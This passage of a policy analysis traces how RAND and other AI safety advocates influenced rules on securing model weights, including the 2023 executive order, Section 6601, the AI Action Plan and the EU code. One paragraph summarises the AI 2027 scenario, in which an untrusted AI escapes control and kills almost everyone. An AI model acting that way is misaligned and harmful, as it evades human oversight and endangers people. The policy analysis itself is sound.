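odds of influence after a match = odds before × (chance of a match with influence / chance of a match without it)

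A phrase that everyone uses is about as likely to appear either way, so it leaves the odds almost unchanged.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023, he suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He also wanted defence contracts with AI developers to include strong protection against model theft.

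His colleague Jeff Alstott went further in September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). He asked the government to require that models trained with more than 10^26 operations be secured against theft. The requirement would have covered the people who ran the hardware as well as those who handled the code.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six weeks later. The order (Federal Register, 2023) uses the law Matheny had named, requires reports on largely the same three subjects, and sets its main threshold at Alstott's figure of 10^26.

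Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 50% chance that RAND influenced the order, and that the thresholds had an 80% chance of matching if it did and a 10% chance if it didn't. The match would then raise the probability of influence to 89%. However, Alstott may have taken the number from White House officials who were already drafting the order. If that possibility raised the chance of a match without RAND's influence to 40%, the probability of influence would be only 67%.

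Press reports make it more likely that RAND influenced the order. Senator Ted Cruz summarised them in a hostile letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to the letter, Matheny said days before the signing that RAND had helped with the order. Politico later reported that RAND's senior information scientist, the post Alstott held, and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting duties. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

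In another statement in 2025, quoted in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*, RAND said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that its researchers had provided expertise when policymakers asked. Both statements could be true if Matheny was describing his staff's work. RAND and its critics therefore agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much.

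Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It covered most of his subjects but weakened some of the recommendations. Alstott wanted developers to be required to secure their models, but the order only required them to report how they did so. He also wanted independent assessors to review models and unsafe ones to be held back, but the order instead required developers to report their own test results.

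The order might have included the clause on weights even without RAND. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo said that neither he nor his RAND centre had known about the order, and that developers' voluntary commitments already covered the security of weights. His account rules out his team's research as a direct source, but not the work of Alstott and his colleagues. The commitments did not include reporting to the government, so Matheny's testimony is a closer precedent for the reporting duty.

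RAND's funding has attracted more suspicion than its drafting. Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, gave RAND $16 million in 2023, and that Matheny sat on a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), $10.5 million came in October 2023, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Biden signed the order that same month, but RAND had already made proposals in April and September, so the gift is a poor explanation for them. The connections do show that RAND was not a neutral outsider and that advocates and developers are not clearly separate.

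RAND very probably influenced the reporting section. It is less certain that the order would have left out weights without RAND.

### The NSA guidance law

The June 2025 House bill includes the study of a secure government project to build advanced AI, an idea that a general worry about China would not easily produce. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI had already promoted such projects, and the bill seemed to point the NSA to RAND for advice.

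The sponsors did not credit any of them in their announcement. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) quotes all four sponsors, and each talks about foreign adversaries or winning the AI race. The only evidence it cites is DeepSeek's alleged distillation of American models. Darin LaHood, the lead sponsor, told Fox News that the American lead over China was short and that his committee had uncovered the evidence about DeepSeek. Senator Mark Kelly's office traced the idea for the Senate version to his own AI roadmap.

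Legislators have good reasons to present a bill as their own, so their silence does not rule out that advocates helped draft it. But Congress removed the study before passing Section 6601. Officials who were worried about Chinese theft could have written the text that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), without reading any of the advocates' work.

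Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had endorsed the House bill, later listed five AI provisions it liked in the defense act. It said it had directly advocated for Section 1513, on security in military AI contracts, and had helped with two others. Section 6601 is not on the list. Because ARI has an incentive to claim credit, the omission is mild evidence that it did not play a large part in that section's final text. ARI's claim about Section 1513 suggests that advocates may have had more effect on that section, which was less publicised, but a legislator or a dated draft would need to confirm this.

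### The AI Action Plan and the EU code

The AI Action Plan comes closest to the advocates' work in its goal for government data centres, which resembles SL5. But military officials would know without advocates that states spy on secret computers, so the goal may not have come from advocacy. The clause on helping developers is too vague to trace to one source, and no official appears to have publicly credited a safety group for it.

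The plan also influenced the advocates. RAND told Fox News that much of its analysis focused on key parts of the plan, including secure data centres. If a think tank studies what an administration already wants, its work will have much in common with the administration's later policy, whether or not it influenced that policy.

The EU code of practice is the clearest case of advocacy's influence because it cites RAND's 2024 report and names much the same attackers as the report's security level 3 (SL3). Rivalry with China does not explain why European drafters would cite RAND. But the AI Act already required adequate cybersecurity, so the drafters would have had to write something about security even without any advocacy.

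| Policy | Distinctive ideas in the text | Credit | Could other causes explain it? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Yes, in the reporting duties | RAND acknowledges contributing | Partly, since developers had already promised to protect weights | Substantial influence on reporting | High for the section, moderate for the clause on weights |
| Section 6601 | Strong in the House bill, weak in the law | Sponsors cite China and their own work | Yes, for most of the final text | Some influence on the bill, little visible in the law | Moderate |
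| AI Action Plan | Weak | None found | Yes | Little demonstrated influence on lab security | Low to moderate |
| EU code | Yes, in the attackers and reporting | The code cites RAND | Not the reference to RAND, though the legal duty already existed | Clear influence on how developers show compliance | High |

### China, property and sudden events

Competition with China is the best alternative to advocacy as an explanation for the American policies of 2025. It can explain why both parties backed the NSA bill and why the AI Action Plan mentions theft. It explains details such as a hypothetical government project less well, because a legislator who only wanted to stop China could have proposed tougher prosecutions or sanctions instead.

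Developers want to protect their property, which explains policies that offer them free help better than it explains binding rules. A company has reason to want intelligence about thieves whatever it thinks about AI safety, but less reason to want outside auditors. The best evidence of safety groups' influence therefore comes from policies that they want and developers dislike. The White House and Congress mostly did not adopt such policies, which suggests that safety groups had more success when they wanted the same things as industry. Anthropic is hard to classify because it has asked for binding rules and also stands to gain from protection.

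Dates rule out some events as explanations. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, so it could not have influenced the 2023 order. The announcement of Mythos and the break-ins by AI agents came in 2026, after all four policies, so they can explain only later measures. Goldman (2026) wrote in May, in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, that the administration was about to adopt many of the policies it had opposed. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described plans for a formal government review of new models.

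Sudden events can also help advocacy, because they make officials look for ideas and an advocate may have one ready. But officials tend to respond to what just happened. After Mythos, the White House concentrated on models' hacking abilities rather than on IAPS's request to secure weights, and DeepSeek led legislators to write about distillation. Officials may therefore not take up a prepared proposal on weight theft until weights are stolen.

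### Catastrophe or rivalry

Advocates can argue that a stolen model might help someone kill millions of people, or that China might use it to overtake the United States. RAND staff have used both arguments. In 2023 Alstott warned senators about AI that could help one person start a pandemic. In March 2025 his colleague Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that artificial general intelligence might suddenly give one country a decisive "wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025).

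AI 2027, a widely discussed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in spring 2025, combines the argument about competition with China with the argument about losing control of AI. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of a leading American model, which shrinks the American lead just as researchers are finding signs that they cannot trust their newest AI. In one ending, officials decide that they cannot pause with China so close behind, and the AI, which nobody controls, eventually kills almost everyone. A reader could conclude that better security would have given the officials time to stop.

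*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes rivalry between states seriously but does not call for a faster race. They expect that a country trying to dominate the world with AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, and they think this threat could deter all sides from trying. They oppose a secret American crash programme, and they want to keep dangerous models and chips away from terrorists, partly through better security for model weights.

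The highest security levels could undermine deterrence by sabotage. If China and the United States each hold back because the other could disable its most dangerous project, a laboratory that no state can penetrate might weaken the restraint on its owner. SL3 would avoid most of this problem because it is mainly meant to stop criminals and insiders. Advocates of SL5 need to explain how other countries would be reassured about what is happening inside such a laboratory.

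The usual objection to appeals to rivalry is that officials may focus on winning the race and neglect safety. John Moolenaar's first argument for the NSA bill was that the country "must win the AI race", and no provision in Section 6601 calls for developers to use a protected lead for safety work. Aschenbrenner's reply, that a secure lead allows time for safety work, would be stronger if advocates asked for security and safety work together. For instance, they could propose that the government offer security help only to developers that agree to test their models before using them internally.

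Rivalry can also encourage secrecy, and the NSA may keep its guidance and partnerships hidden. Too much secrecy would make it harder for the public to find out about a dangerous model or a careless company. Advocates can answer that a developer needs to hide its weights, insights and detailed defences, but not its safety test results or the number of incidents it has had. A law would have to make this distinction clear, because companies will be tempted to call embarrassing information a security matter.

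The choice of argument may also affect which attackers a policy covers. Section 6601, unlike the House bill, covers only attacks by states. A criminal group that published stolen weights could cause the kind of catastrophe Alstott described, yet the NSA can satisfy the law without considering such groups. The narrower wording fits the sponsors' emphasis on China, though nobody has shown that this emphasis was the reason for it.

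Appeals to catastrophe also carry political risk. David Sacks reportedly dismissed the May 2026 draft order as something "doomers wanted", which shows how an opponent can use that association against even a voluntary policy. But the four cases cannot show which argument works better, because the 2023 order and the 2025 policies came from different administrations.

### What polls could add

No reliable public poll on lab security appears to exist. General polls about AI are a poor substitute because someone who wants the government to regulate chatbots may have no opinion about how a company should protect its model weights.

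A useful poll would have a representative sample and published wording in full. Its questions would include a drawback of tighter security, such as slower research, since almost everyone will say they support preventing theft if there is no drawback. To compare the arguments, pollsters could randomly tell half the respondents about China and the other half about catastrophic misuse. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points. Even a clear result would reveal little about legislators, who hear the arguments from lobbyists and intelligence officials as well as voters.

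### Opponents and the limits of documents

Opponents have had at least as much access to the Trump administration as advocates. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, key architects of its AI agenda. Sacks also signed the AI Action Plan's introduction, so he did not need to lobby from outside to keep mandates out of the plan. He had left his White House post by May 2026, but *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign the order.

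The same tests apply to them. Their campaign came just before Trump cancelled the signing, which is strong evidence that they caused the delay. The order he later signed was nearly identical to the earlier version, so they had less effect on its content. They may have had a larger effect on what officials never proposed, but unproposed measures leave no text to compare with lobbyists' letters.

Published documents tend to exaggerate advocates' influence because think tanks publish their recommendations, while a company's chief executive can telephone the president privately. Anyone who searches enough recommendations will also find some that match government policy. If seven groups each made ten requests, and officials would have adopted a fifth of them anyway, the groups could point to 14 successes without having influenced anything.

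Advocates and their critics also both have reasons to overstate advocacy's influence. An advocacy group wants to show its donors results, and a critic can make a policy look illegitimate by tracing it to a hidden network. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic's estimate that a few wealthy donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. That total covers far more than lab security, and it doesn't show how much the spending influenced policy.

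Documents can also fail to show influence, especially when advocates take government jobs. Lazzaro (2023) summarised a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow can suggest a sentence in a meeting without leaving a record of its source.

According to government records obtained by the Washington Examiner and described in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the White House to work on AI policy. Buchanan came from CSET, which Open Philanthropy largely funded. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often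 support people who already agree with them, so the hiring records do not show that a donor directed policy.

Dated drafts would be better evidence of influence than hiring records or finished policies. For the 2023 order, a historian could check whether the requirement to report on model weights first appeared in a White House draft or a RAND draft. For Section 6601, the committees' successive versions would show when the secure government project was removed, and their correspondence might show who asked for its removal.
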